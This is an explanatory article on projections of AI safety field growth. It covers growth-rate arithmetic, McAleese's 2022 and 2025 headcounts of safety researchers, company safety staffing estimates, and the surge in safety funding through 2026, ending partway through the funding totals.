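# Projections of AI safety field growth against the growth of AI capabilities

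## What the projections compare and how growth rates work

A projection of AI safety field growth is an estimate of how many people, how much money or how much research will go into making artificial intelligence (AI) safe in some future year. Analysts usually count the field in several past years, fit a curve to the counts and extrapolate, which means extending the curve forward on the assumption that the past pattern continues. They then compare the result with the growth of AI itself, because AI developers are also adding staff, money and computing power each year. They make this comparison to judge whether the effort to make AI safe is growing fast enough, relative to AI, to cover the work that needs doing.

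The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations working mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Technical AI safety is research on the AI systems themselves, such as tests of whether a model deceives its users. Non-technical AI safety covers policy, governance, advocacy and forecasting. AI capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities work aims to extend them. The boundary of the safety field is a matter of judgement, so each count includes different people. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated the number of staff at every organisation he could find that did substantial safety work. An academic replied that this measures the number of people at AI safety organisations. It omits researchers who work on safety under another label and includes some employees who do other work.

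McAleese published his analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. It updates a headcount projection he made in 2022. Training programmes also follow these numbers because they supply the field's recruits. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, argues that making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years would take more field-building. Field-building means recruiting, training, funding or connecting people in the field rather than doing its research. Funders make such comparisons too, partly to decide how much to give and partly to persuade others to give. Training programmes and funders both have a stake in concluding that the field should grow, and Kidd declares his own stake.

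### Why the size of the field matters

Much of the interest in headcounts comes from neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem receives. It is used as a sign of how much one more person or dollar would add. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates the good an extra person does by multiplying three factors. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. The third factor is neglectedness, which matters because one more person enlarges a small field by a greater proportion than a large one.

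The reasoning depends on diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals have less valuable work left to do. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. If the benefit is k × ln(N), where N is the number of people and k is a constant, then one more person adds roughly k/N. If the field triples, each further recruit therefore adds about a third as much, unless the problem has also grown. The calculation needs to include the growth of AI for this reason.

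Critics dispute the inference that if few people work on a problem, one more would add a lot. *Against neglectedness*, another forum essay, points to causes in which progress does little good until all the parts are in place. It also objects that the neglectedness heuristic ignores how steeply returns diminish, although its force depends on that steepness. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* adds that there is less reason to expect diminishing returns in altruistic work than for firms in a market, and that returns may even increase. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase at very small scales and inside single organisations, but regards diminishing returns as the norm for a whole problem. These objections weaken the career and funding advice that people draw from the headcounts, but not the headcounts themselves.

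Neglectedness also depends on which resource one counts. The 80,000 Hours scoring table treats 1,000 full-time staff and $100 million of annual spending as equally crowded, or $100,000 per person. When spending per person is far from that figure, counting people and counting money give different scores. Funders of AI safety have made claims about both. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), from a large philanthropic funder until recently called Open Philanthropy, estimated that philanthropy for climate risk was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety, and argued that extra money would therefore still do a great deal. A year later, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* emphasized staff instead, saying that there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

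### Stocks, flows and compound growth

A headcount is a stock, a quantity measured at one moment. Grants, new papers and new hires are flows, measured over a period, usually a year. A stock changes by the difference between what flows in and what flows out, so a field of 1,000 people that loses 100 a year must recruit 350 to grow by 25 percent. If the net gain is the same every year, the growth rate falls. A net gain of 250 people a year is 25 percent growth on the first 1,000, then 20 percent, then about 17 percent. To keep the rate at 25 percent, the net gain has to rise by 25 percent a year.

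Counts of people usually use the full-time equivalent, or FTE. The United Nations trade and development body defines one FTE as the hours of one full-time employee (UNCTAD, *FTE*), so two half-time researchers make one FTE. For organisations with broader interests, McAleese had to guess what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety, so the total depends on those guesses.

Funding growth depends partly on when the money is counted. A commitment is a sum that a funder has promised, and the payments may stretch over several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An analyst could record the full $68 million in the year it was promised or spread it over the grant's term at about $23 million a year. When commitments are rising quickly, the first method shows a larger jump than grantees will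 see in their yearly budgets. On the AI side, the comparable flow is capital expenditure (capex), which is company spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and chips. This spending builds up a stock of computing power. Training compute is a separate measure, the total number of calculations used to train one AI model.

Most of the projections assume compound growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage each year. If a field has N(0) people at the start and grows at an annual rate g, then after t years it has

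N(t) = N(0) × (1 + g)^t

and the time it takes to double is ln(2) / ln(1 + g). Projections for the safety field have mostly used rates between 20 and 30 percent. These look close together, but after ten years the fastest of them gives a field more than twice the size of the slowest.

| Annual growth rate | Doubling time | Multiple after 5 years | Multiple after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 years | 2.5 | 6.2 |
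| 25% | 3.1 years | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 3.7 | 13.8 |

The formula can also be rearranged to give the annual growth rate between two counts: g = (N(t)/N(0))^(1/t) − 1. Kidd's tenfold expansion in eight years requires growth of about 33 percent a year, and the hundredfold expansion requires about 78 percent. At 25 percent, the field would be about six times its present size after eight years. A rate calculated from two counts can differ from the rate of a curve fitted to a longer series, because the fitted curve uses all the years and need not pass through either end point. Two analysts can therefore report different growth rates from the same data without either making a mistake.

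Percentages are awkward for quantities that grow very fast, so analysts use multiples instead. A quantity that grows "5x per year" ends the year at five times its starting size, an increase of 400 percent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of measurements, gives this rate for the training compute of leading language models. It also expresses the rate as a doubling every 5.2 months, or as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

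### Ratios and gaps

To compare two growing quantities, divide one by the other. Let R(t) be the ratio of safety effort to capabilities effort in year t, with g_s the growth rate of safety and g_c the growth rate of capabilities. Then

R(t) = R(0) × ((1 + g_s)/(1 + g_c))^t

Suppose safety grows at 25 percent a year and capabilities at 35 percent. Each year the ratio of safety to capabilities is multiplied by 1.25/1.35, or about 0.926, so it falls by 7.4 percent. Subtracting one rate from the other would give 10 percent, which overstates the decline. The ratio halves in ln(2) / ln(1.35/1.25) years, or about nine. In that time the safety field becomes about 7.5 times larger, which would look like rapid growth to people working in it, but capabilities work becomes about 15 times larger. If there was one safety worker for every 50 capabilities workers at the start, there is one for every 100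 at the end.

The absolute gap, the difference between the two quantities, can widen even as the ratio improves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and that safety grows at 50 percent a year and capabilities at 20 percent. After one year there are 150 and 12,000. The ratio has improved from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, but the gap has widened from 9,900 people to 11,850, because capabilities added 2,000 people and safety added 50. The same figures can therefore support both the statement that safety is "catching up" and the statement that it is "falling further behind". The gap keeps widening until the ratio reaches g_c/g_s, which is 40 percent in this case, and that takes 17 years. Safety then catches up with capabilities in under four more years.

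Which measure matters depends on how much safety work a given amount of AI progress requires. If every new capabilities project needs its own safety checks, the need grows with the number of projects, and the ratio is the natural measure. If one good method protects many systems, a small field can serve a large industry, and a falling ratio is less alarming. The ratio is harder to interpret when it compares quantities in different units. For example, the number of safety researchers per unit of training compute has no natural target value. Only the direction of change is informative, and only if the need for safety work rises in proportion to compute. If the need rose with the logarithm of compute instead, fivefold annual growth in compute would add the same amount of work each year, and a safety field growing at 25 percent a year would eventually outpace it.

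### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

People, money and compute are inputs, while papers, software tools and policy proposals are outputs. The outcome the safety field wants is a lower risk of severe harm. The distinction between inputs, outputs and outcomes is standard in evaluating aid programmes. In the OECD and Islamic Development Bank's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), the steps from outputs to outcomes and then to wider impacts hold only under assumptions that may be untested. A growth rate measured at one stage applies to the next only under such an assumption.

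Even two inputs, such as spending and headcount, can grow at different rates. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to plan for higher salaries and larger compute budgets. If a field's spending doubles in a year while its cost per person rises by 60 percent, headcount grows by only 25 percent (2/1.6 = 1.25). Hiring also lags behind funding, because organisations need time to plan and expand.

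There is strong evidence that research output can grow more slowly than the resources put in. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the product of the number of researchers and their productivity. They found that across several industries the number of researchers was rising while their productivity fell sharply. Doubling computer chip density at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed a general rule that in fields made up of many separate problems, returns vary roughly with the logarithm of the resources put in, so exponentially growing inputs give only linear progress. Cotton-Barratt's example is the number of new drugs approved in the United States, which rose roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially.

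AI safety may be too young for that rule. Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and cites a study which found that the number of first-rate contributors in new fields grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. Under a square-root law, inputs growing at 25 percent a year would give output growing at about 12 percent a year. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of contributors is an uncertain proxy for progress, and nobody has shown which curve fits AI safety.

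Output can also grow faster than useful results. MIT Sloan describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI tools substantially raised software developers' productivity, but the gain did not necessarily carry through to final outcomes. Safety researchers use the same tools, so an increase in their papers or code may partly reflect that these take less work to produce.

Outcomes are the hardest to track because the standard for success rises with the stakes. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay whose curves come from its author's intuition rather than data, depicts models becoming better aligned with their developers' intentions as they grow more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes of using them. Coefficient Giving also distinguishes its own figures from outcomes, describing dollars as a proxy and progress on the problems as the goal.

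Most of the available evidence is about inputs. For the safety field, headcounts based on lists of organisations and training programmes' application and placement records cover people, and funders' grant totals cover money. The main measure of output is the number of safety papers that large machine-learning conferences accept. For capabilities, Epoch AI and others track training compute, chip sales, investment and models' test scores. The projections leave out reductions in risk, which have no agreed unit of measurement.

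## Counting people: the 2022 projection and the 2025 recount

McAleese's 2022 post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which contains his original projection, gathers several rough early estimates of the field's size. The news site Vox put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at about 50 in 2020. A 2021 presentation put it at fewer than 100, and two forum posts from 2022 gave about 150 and between 100 and 200. 80,000 Hours more broadly counted everyone working to reduce existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) and estimated about 300 people in 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 to 1,500.

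Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued on Twitter in 2022 that AI safety was not saturated. He said there were only about ten groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 people, compared with about 30 in 2017. That is growth of about 27 percent a year. These numbers are round, and the rate is sensitive to the 2017 figure. Starting from 40 people would give 20 percent, and starting from 20 would give 38 percent.

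Most of the other estimates come from different people using different boundaries, so the differences between them do not measure growth. The same is true of successive estimates from 80,000 Hours. In December 2022 it raised its figure from 300 to 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000, and explained that the estimate had improved but the field had not noticeably changed. It had combined three methods, including one based on a public database of AI safety organisations, which gave a mean of 196 technical workers, and one that counted a share of academic computer science, which gave 580. Whether to include academics therefore made a bigger difference to the estimate than several years of growth at the rate Todd's figures imply.

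### The 2022 count

McAleese made his own estimate by listing organisations and guessing how many full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers each had working on existential risk from AI. He counted engineers and analysts as researchers. He relied most on web pages that listed an organisation's researchers, then on asking people who worked there, then on counting the authors named on its publications, and least on LinkedIn.

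The technical list has 197 researchers in 21 named groups. The largest were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university research centre, with 25, and the AI developers OpenAI and DeepMind, with 20 each. Another row, "Other", covers 80 people who worked at none of these groups, including independent researchers, trainees and graduate students. McAleese compiled that row after a reader complained of double counting. He had originally treated authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, as a separate group, although many worked at organisations already on the list.

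McAleese's estimates added up to 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical researchers (range 41 to 203), which he rounded to 300 and 100, or 400 in all. The ranges are very wide because he added up the lower bounds for all the groups and then the upper bounds. This overstates the uncertainty from separate mistakes at different organisations, which would partly cancel out, but it is more reasonable for a mistake about what counts as AI safety, which would shift many estimates in the same direction.

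The non-technical count was the weaker of the two, as McAleese acknowledged. When his total was 93, a reader argued that it should be about 55 because several of the policy institutes on the list had only a few people working on AI safety. McAleese removed two organisations and lowered his counts for others, including the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, which went from 10 people to 4.

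### From one count to a forecast

A single count cannot show growth, so McAleese estimated earlier numbers from founding dates. He listed each group's founding year and 2022 size, and assumed that each had grown in a straight line from zero. His table lists CHAI with 30 researchers and a founding year of 2016, so the model adds five people a year, reaching 15 in 2019. McAleese added up the groups for each year since 2000 and fitted an exponential curve to the totals, which gave a growth rate of 28 percent a year. He did the same for the number of organisations, which needs no assumption about their sizes, and got 14 percent.

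The 28 percent is therefore not a measurement of past headcounts. Applying the straight-line assumption to his table gives about 40 researchers in 2017, fairly close to Todd's 30, but about 107 in 2020, twice the figure Vox reported. The table also leaves out any group that closed before 2022, which makes the early counts too low and the growth rate too high.

McAleese extended both curves, projecting that the number of technical organisations would double from 20 to 40 by 2029 and that the number of technical researchers would rise from about 200 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028. In the post's conclusion, he gave slower forecasts of 40 organisations by 2030 and 1,000 researchers by 2030, starting from 300. The two researcher forecasts imply quite different growth rates. At 28 percent a year, a field of 300 would pass 1,000 in under five years, around 2027. To reach 1,000 in 2030, it would need to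 grow by only 16 percent a year.

McAleese expected growth of 10 to 30 percent a year to continue, for three reasons. First, donors in the effective altruism movement had increased their funding, and AI companies would earn enough to pay for safety research themselves. Second, people would find the risks easier to believe in as AI advanced. Third, researchers could experiment on systems more like the ones they were worried about. He expected the number of posts and papers to grow in proportion to the number of researchers.

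### The 2025 recount

McAleese repeated the exercise in September 2025 for *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS also shared data. McAleese estimated each organisation's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. He described the final figures as intuitive guesses and gave no ranges this time.

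He arrived at 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49 organisations, or about 1,100 people. The first version of the post had 620 technical FTEs, but a reader noticed that its table listed Apart Research, a group that runs research events and fellowships, twice.

New exponential curves gave growth of 24 percent a year for technical organisations and 21 percent for technical FTEs. For the non-technical field, McAleese found that a straight line fitted well and reported growth of about 30 percent a year. The percentage growth rate declines over time when growth is linear, so the 30 percent must be an average or the rate at one point in time.

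McAleese compared the recount with his old model, which had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The new count was 25 percent higher than the prediction. He put the error at about 20 percent because he measured it against the new count.

Most of that error came from the starting point, not the growth rate. The founding-year table behind the old model adds up to 237 researchers, 40 fewer than the main table in the same post. It omits four of the main table's groups, lists 50 people from the Alignment Forum where the main table lists 80 under "Other", and keeps some group sizes that McAleese had since revised. A curve that passes through about 230 in 2022 and rises by 28 percent a year reaches 484 in 2025. At the same rate, starting from the 277 he counted gives 581 and starting from the rounded 300 gives 629, and the recount of 604 falls between these two.

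The 28 percent rate therefore predicted growth over the three years well, perhaps better than its method gave reason to expect. But the two counts are not directly comparable, because in 2025 McAleese found many organisations that had existed in 2022 but were missing from his first list, and he handled independent researchers differently.

### Growth or better coverage

The 2025 table lists 39 technical groups founded in 2022 or earlier, but in 2022 McAleese put the number of organisations at 20. His forecast of 40 organisations by 2029 was therefore almost true when he made it. Growth from 39 to the recount's 67 active organisations is about 20 percent a year, which is faster than the 14 percent he projected, but the recount is not evidence that the number tripled in three years.

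The table below makes the same comparison for people, sorting the FTEs in both counts by whether their group appeared on one list or both.

| Technical groups | Number of groups | 2022 count | 2025 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists and still active | 17 | 167 | 223 |
| On the 2022 list, closed or absent by 2025 | 4 | 30 | 0 |
| Already existed in 2022, but only on the 2025 list | 20 | no separate figure | 143 |
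| Started after 2022 | 29 | 0 | 238 |
| "Other", mainly independents and students | – | 80 | no such row |
| Total | | 277 | 604 |

The 17 groups on both lists grew by only a third in three years, or about 10 percent a year. Almost all of the net increase came from Anthropic, an AI developer, which went from 15 to 40, and Apart Research, which went from 4 to 30. Several well-known groups shrank in McAleese's estimates, including OpenAI's safety staff (20 to 15) and CHAI (25 to 10), although the CHAI figure is too low, as described below.

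Much more of the growth came from new organisations, which had 238 FTEs in 2025. Five of them accounted for 60 percent of that total: the UK government's AI Security Institute (50), the independent model testers METR (31) and Apollo Research (19), and the research organisations Goodfire (29) and Transluce (15). McAleese noted in 2022 that many influential safety organisations were very new, and expected that some of the most influential ones did not yet exist. Projections based only on hiring at known organisations would have missed most of the growth.

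The 143 FTEs at older groups that he added in 2025 are harder to interpret. Some of these people were probably working in the field in 2022 but not counted. Others may have been in the "Other" row, which included trainees at MATS, and some had not yet joined. A cautious estimate drops the "Other" row, since the recount has no equivalent, and assumes that the 20 added groups were already at their 2025 size in 2022. On those assumptions, the field grew from 340 to 604, or 21 percent a year. If the added groups instead grew by a third, like the groups on both lists, the field grew from about 304, or 26 percent a year.

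Comparing the rounded totals, 300 and 600, gives the same rate. Better coverage raised the second count, but the loss of the "Other" row lowered it, and the two changes may roughly cancel out. The technical figures best support a growth rate of 20–30% a year.

### Why the fitted rate came out lower

The recount's curve gives a growth rate of 21 percent for technical FTEs, compared with 28 percent in the earlier model. This does not show that growth slowed, because McAleese changed how he estimated past staffing. In the recount, he assumed that every organisation had been its 2025 size since it was founded. For example, he counted 30 safety staff at DeepMind for every year from 2010, when the company began.

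A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were then working on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in McAleese's series. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation starts with one person and adds people at a constant rate, which is close to what he had done in 2022. He added that this assumption would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

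McAleese counted 277 technical FTEs in 2022, the only past year with a direct count, and neither assumption reproduces that figure. If every group in the 2025 table had always been its present size, the field would have had 386 technical FTEs in 2022 and grown 16 percent a year from then to 2025. If the same groups had each grown in a straight line from zero, the field would have had about 132 in 2022 and grown 66 percent a year.

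| Basis of comparison | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, rounded counts | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Technical, unrounded counts | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| Technical, named groups only, added groups at 2025 size | 340 | 604 | 21% |
| Technical, every group always at its 2025 size | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Technical, every group growing in a straight line from zero | 132 | 604 | 66% |
| Non-technical, rounded counts | 100 | 500 | 71% |
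| All AI safety, rounded counts | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The fitted curves cover more years than the comparisons of two counts, but the figures for those earlier years are mostly assumed. The two counts are better evidence of recent growth, even though they differ in coverage. Their main weakness is the wide range of the 2022 estimate. The technical field had barely grown by 2025 if the true 2022 figure was 558, the upper bound, but had grown by more than 80 percent a year if it was 99.

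The constant-size assumption also explains an apparent slowdown at the end of the series. A reader pointed out that the curves for technical organisations and FTEs seemed to flatten in 2025, more like an S-curve than an exponential. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data excluded organisations that would start later in the year. The fixed sizes also contribute, because the total can rise only when a new organisation appears, not when existing ones hire. Organisations founded in 2023 add 136 FTEs to the series, those founded in 2024 add 83 and those founded in 2025 add only 24. But the 2023 organisations had had two years to hire by the time McAleese counted them, while some of the 2025 ones were a few months old, so the series would flatten in its last year even if the field were growing steadily.

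### The non-technical field

The rounded counts for non-technical work show it growing fivefold in three years, or 71 percent a year. Some of that growth is certainly real. Governments had set up new bodies, and the 2025 list includes 50 FTEs at the European AI Office and 25 at the UK AI Security Institute, neither of which existed in 2022. Advocacy groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign for limits on AI development, also started in this period. In all, organisations dating from 2023 or later account for 195 of the 489 FTEs in the published table. (The table is slightly shorter than the list behind McAleese's total of 500.)

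Another 128 FTEs work at 13 older organisations that were missing from the 2022 list. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the social effects of AI in general. McAleese also widened the category. In 2022 he counted researchers, and a reader objected to his figure for the Future of Life Institute because the institute did more policy and field-building than research. By 2025 he counted everyone who worked on policy, governance or advocacy. Someone who lobbied for AI regulation in both years might therefore appear only in the second count.

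The 12 organisations on both non-technical lists grew from 76 people to 166, or about 30 percent a year. Even this rate is probably too high. McAleese had reduced his count for the Leverhulme Centre to 4 people in 2022, but he listed 25 in 2025. A member of the centre's staff replied that this figure covered a very broad range of work in governance, ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. A quarter of 25 is about 6, so the centre may have added about two relevant people since 2022. The staff member expected similar overcounting at other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated in some cases and offered to reduce the figure.

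The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar is the one piece of evidence that does not depend on lists of organisations. McAleese found 45 in 2022, and by 2025 there were more than 300. That is growth of nearly 90 percent a year, but researchers choose these labels themselves, and some of the increase must come from established scholars who adopted a newly popular term. The increase supports the view that non-technical work grew faster than technical work, but it does not show by how much.

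The total rose from 400 to 1,100, or 40 percent a year, but 400 of the 700 additional people were in non-technical work, where the data are weaker. Part of the increase reflects a change of definition, so projecting the whole field forward at 40 percent a year would treat that change as continuing growth.

### Who the lists miss

Most readers who commented on the recount thought it was too low. Some of the missing people work at universities. The academic who objected to counting only the staff of AI safety organisations was a member of CHAI, and he estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 in the recount. McAleese agreed that his method misses some people entirely, such as someone who calls themselves a language model researcher and spends part of their time on alignment.

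The same critic found many Chinese groups missing from the technical list, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. The list has one research group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The non-technical list has a few more Chinese organisations. McAleese asked for the names of others to add. Another reader thought McAleese had left out dozens of organisations doing at least some AI safety work. McAleese replied that he had not come across the ones the reader named.

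The other large gap was at AI companies. In the recount, Anthropic had 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. One reader was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese said he had looked at the companies' research agendas and publications and included teams that worked full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. He thought he might be underestimating companies that had grown quickly. He added that many employees who sometimes work on safety could add up to a large number of FTEs.

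These gaps affect the estimated size of the field more than its growth rate. The estimated rate would be unaffected if McAleese missed the same proportion of people in both years, but too low if the missing groups grew faster than the listed ones. In an earlier discussion, McAleese suspected that AI safety work had grown faster in academia than at new organisations linked to effective altruism, though he had no data on this.

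One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. His 2022 series showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 series showed more than 100 for the same year. The reader argued that if McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, the latest count was probably also missing people, and the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and had also changed the model to count each organisation at its present size in every year.

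The change of model was by far the larger factor. Groups that existed by 2016 have 108 FTEs in the 2025 table, and only 9 of these belong to groups missing from the 2022 founding-year table. The revision for 2016 is therefore weak evidence of how many people McAleese overlooks. The 20 older groups he added in 2025 are a better guide. They have 143 FTEs, about half of the 277 he counted in 2022. Since some of these people joined later or were already in the "Other" row, the undercount from missing groups was probably below 50 percent. The same proportion in 2025 would give at most about 900 technical FTEs, before any correction for groups that are listed with too few people.

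### Estimates since the recount

The most detailed newer figures cover the AI companies. They come from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column from March, also published by Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The companies had declined to give figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate based on LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. They made up about 3 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

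These numbers are several times higher than McAleese's. Six months earlier, he counted 85 technical FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus 20 non-technical FTEs at the first two, and did not include xAI. But Glass.ai used a much wider definition, which included people who keep AI tools secure or stop them from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). The difference between McAleese's total of 105 and Glass.ai's 373 therefore does not measure six months of hiring.

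The companies that replied thought even the wider count was too low. Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team across the company contributed to it. None of the three gave its own number, and xAI did not reply. Companies have an interest in a high figure, and there may be no single correct figure when safety is part of many jobs. Olson acknowledged that searching public data gives only a rough approximation and probably misses some staff.

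Company teams can also disappear quickly, which makes it hard to extrapolate from their size. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and promised 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. According to Mint, the company dissolved the team within a year and both of its leaders left.

Estimates for the whole field have become higher and less precise. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says the count of 1,100 may be too low because it includes only organisations that explicitly present their work as AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Answering a reader of his newsletter, Todd said he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. He based this on his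 knowledge of the organisations in the field. He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, but that these were unpublished.

Neither of these estimates comes with a list of organisations or an earlier figure on the same basis, so they can't be used to measure growth. Comparing "a few thousand" with the 400 of 2022 doesn't show that the field grew tenfold. Weronika Zurek looked for a better estimate in April 2026 while writing *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring. Zurek found no dependable headcount for 2026 and included one in a list of information that should be published. The latest high-quality estimate the review cites is the 80,000 Hours figure of 400, which is older than McAleese's recount.

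The available counts partly test the forecasts. Growth of 28 percent a year from 400 people in 2022 would have produced about 1,070 by 2026, and McAleese had already counted 1,100 in 2025, though he defined the field more broadly. The technical field alone would need to grow 18 percent a year from its 2025 count to reach 1,000 people by 2028, or 11 percent a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. Both rates are below nearly all estimates of its recent growth. If McAleese's critics are right about the people he missed at universities, in China and inside AI companies, the technical field may already have passed 1,000.

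## Counting money: from slow growth to the surge of 2025 and 2026

Spending on AI safety has grown much less steadily than the number of people in the field. It roughly doubled each year in the mid-2010s, then fell in 2023 after a large donor went bankrupt. In 2025 and 2026, it rose several times faster than the 20 to 30 percent a year that analysts have used to project the field's size.

### The record up to 2024

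In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent AI. He found that spending grew by an average of 94 percent a year, from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. His very loose forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million. The field could grow this fast because it started so small. In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did almost all of the work.

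Farquhar tried to record money in the year of the work it paid for. For one set of grants awarded in 2015, he assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37 percent in 2016 and 31 percent in 2017. He also warned that spending may have grown faster than effort. He assumed that AI companies spent $300,000 per researcher, so a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI could add about ten times as much to total spending as they had before. He saw a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when several academic grants would end.

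Any funding cliff was short-lived. 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. That is growth of 83 percent a year from Farquhar's 2016 figure, although the later estimate relies on grant records and counts a different set of spending.

McAleese, who made the headcounts, also added up the grants that the main funders had published since 2014 and found that the total had risen by an average of about $13 million a year. Starting from Farquhar's 2014 figure, funding growing at that rate would reach about $130 million in 2024, an increase of only 11 percent over the year before.

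Funding fell sharply in 2023, which the average doesn't show. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up the Future Fund, which McAleese estimates gave about $32 million to AI safety by August. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the bankruptcy process required many recipients to return donations made in the previous three months. McAleese's figures for the Future Fund and three other funders total about $117 million in 2022. The other three gave about $80 million in 2023, so the total fell by 31 percent. Giving by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) fell from $73 million to $46 million, while giving by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, rose from $7 million to $30 million. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals varied widely anyway because it made large multi-year grants.

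At the end of 2024, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that funding had not kept pace with the field's growth since the release of ChatGPT. He had just helped SFF choose its grants. The fund had given more than $19 million, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, and still left gaps. Todd was unsure what would happen next, but expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

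### The break in trend

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, an increase of 109 percent. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year, which would be an increase of at least 185 percent. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If these grants are part of the larger totals, they account for about 60 percent of that year's increase. The letter explains that more capable AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable, so by early 2025 the main obstacles were money and talent rather than a shortage of useful research directions. Coefficient Giving published a detailed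 call for proposals and changed its approval process to make grants faster.

In the same letter, dated March 2026, the funder warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Helping to start new organisations takes a lot of staff time, and some teams planned to concentrate on groups that could absorb large sums in 2027 and 2028. Six months later, the funder expected to nearly triple its commitments. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had not foreseen the increase, so an outside analyst extrapolating from past grants could hardly have predicted it.

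Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for the surge. The first was that many experts had come to think transformative AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, possibly within a few years. Its head of AI grantmaking had also shortened their own timeline, citing the progress of AI models that carry out programming tasks on their own and the revenue growth of the leading companies. The second was that it expected a wave of new donors. Organisations take time to expand, so money they receive now is worth more to them than money that arrives in two years. Part of the surge is therefore preparation for a larger one, and would look premature if the new donors did not appear.

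The funder also now requires approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated a typical grant. Its grants have become much larger, and it made most of its global catastrophic risk grants above $20 million in 2026.

### Adding up the main funders

Manifund, a platform where donors fund publicly posted projects, publishes the most complete tally, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The 1 November edition lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, a rise of 227 percent.

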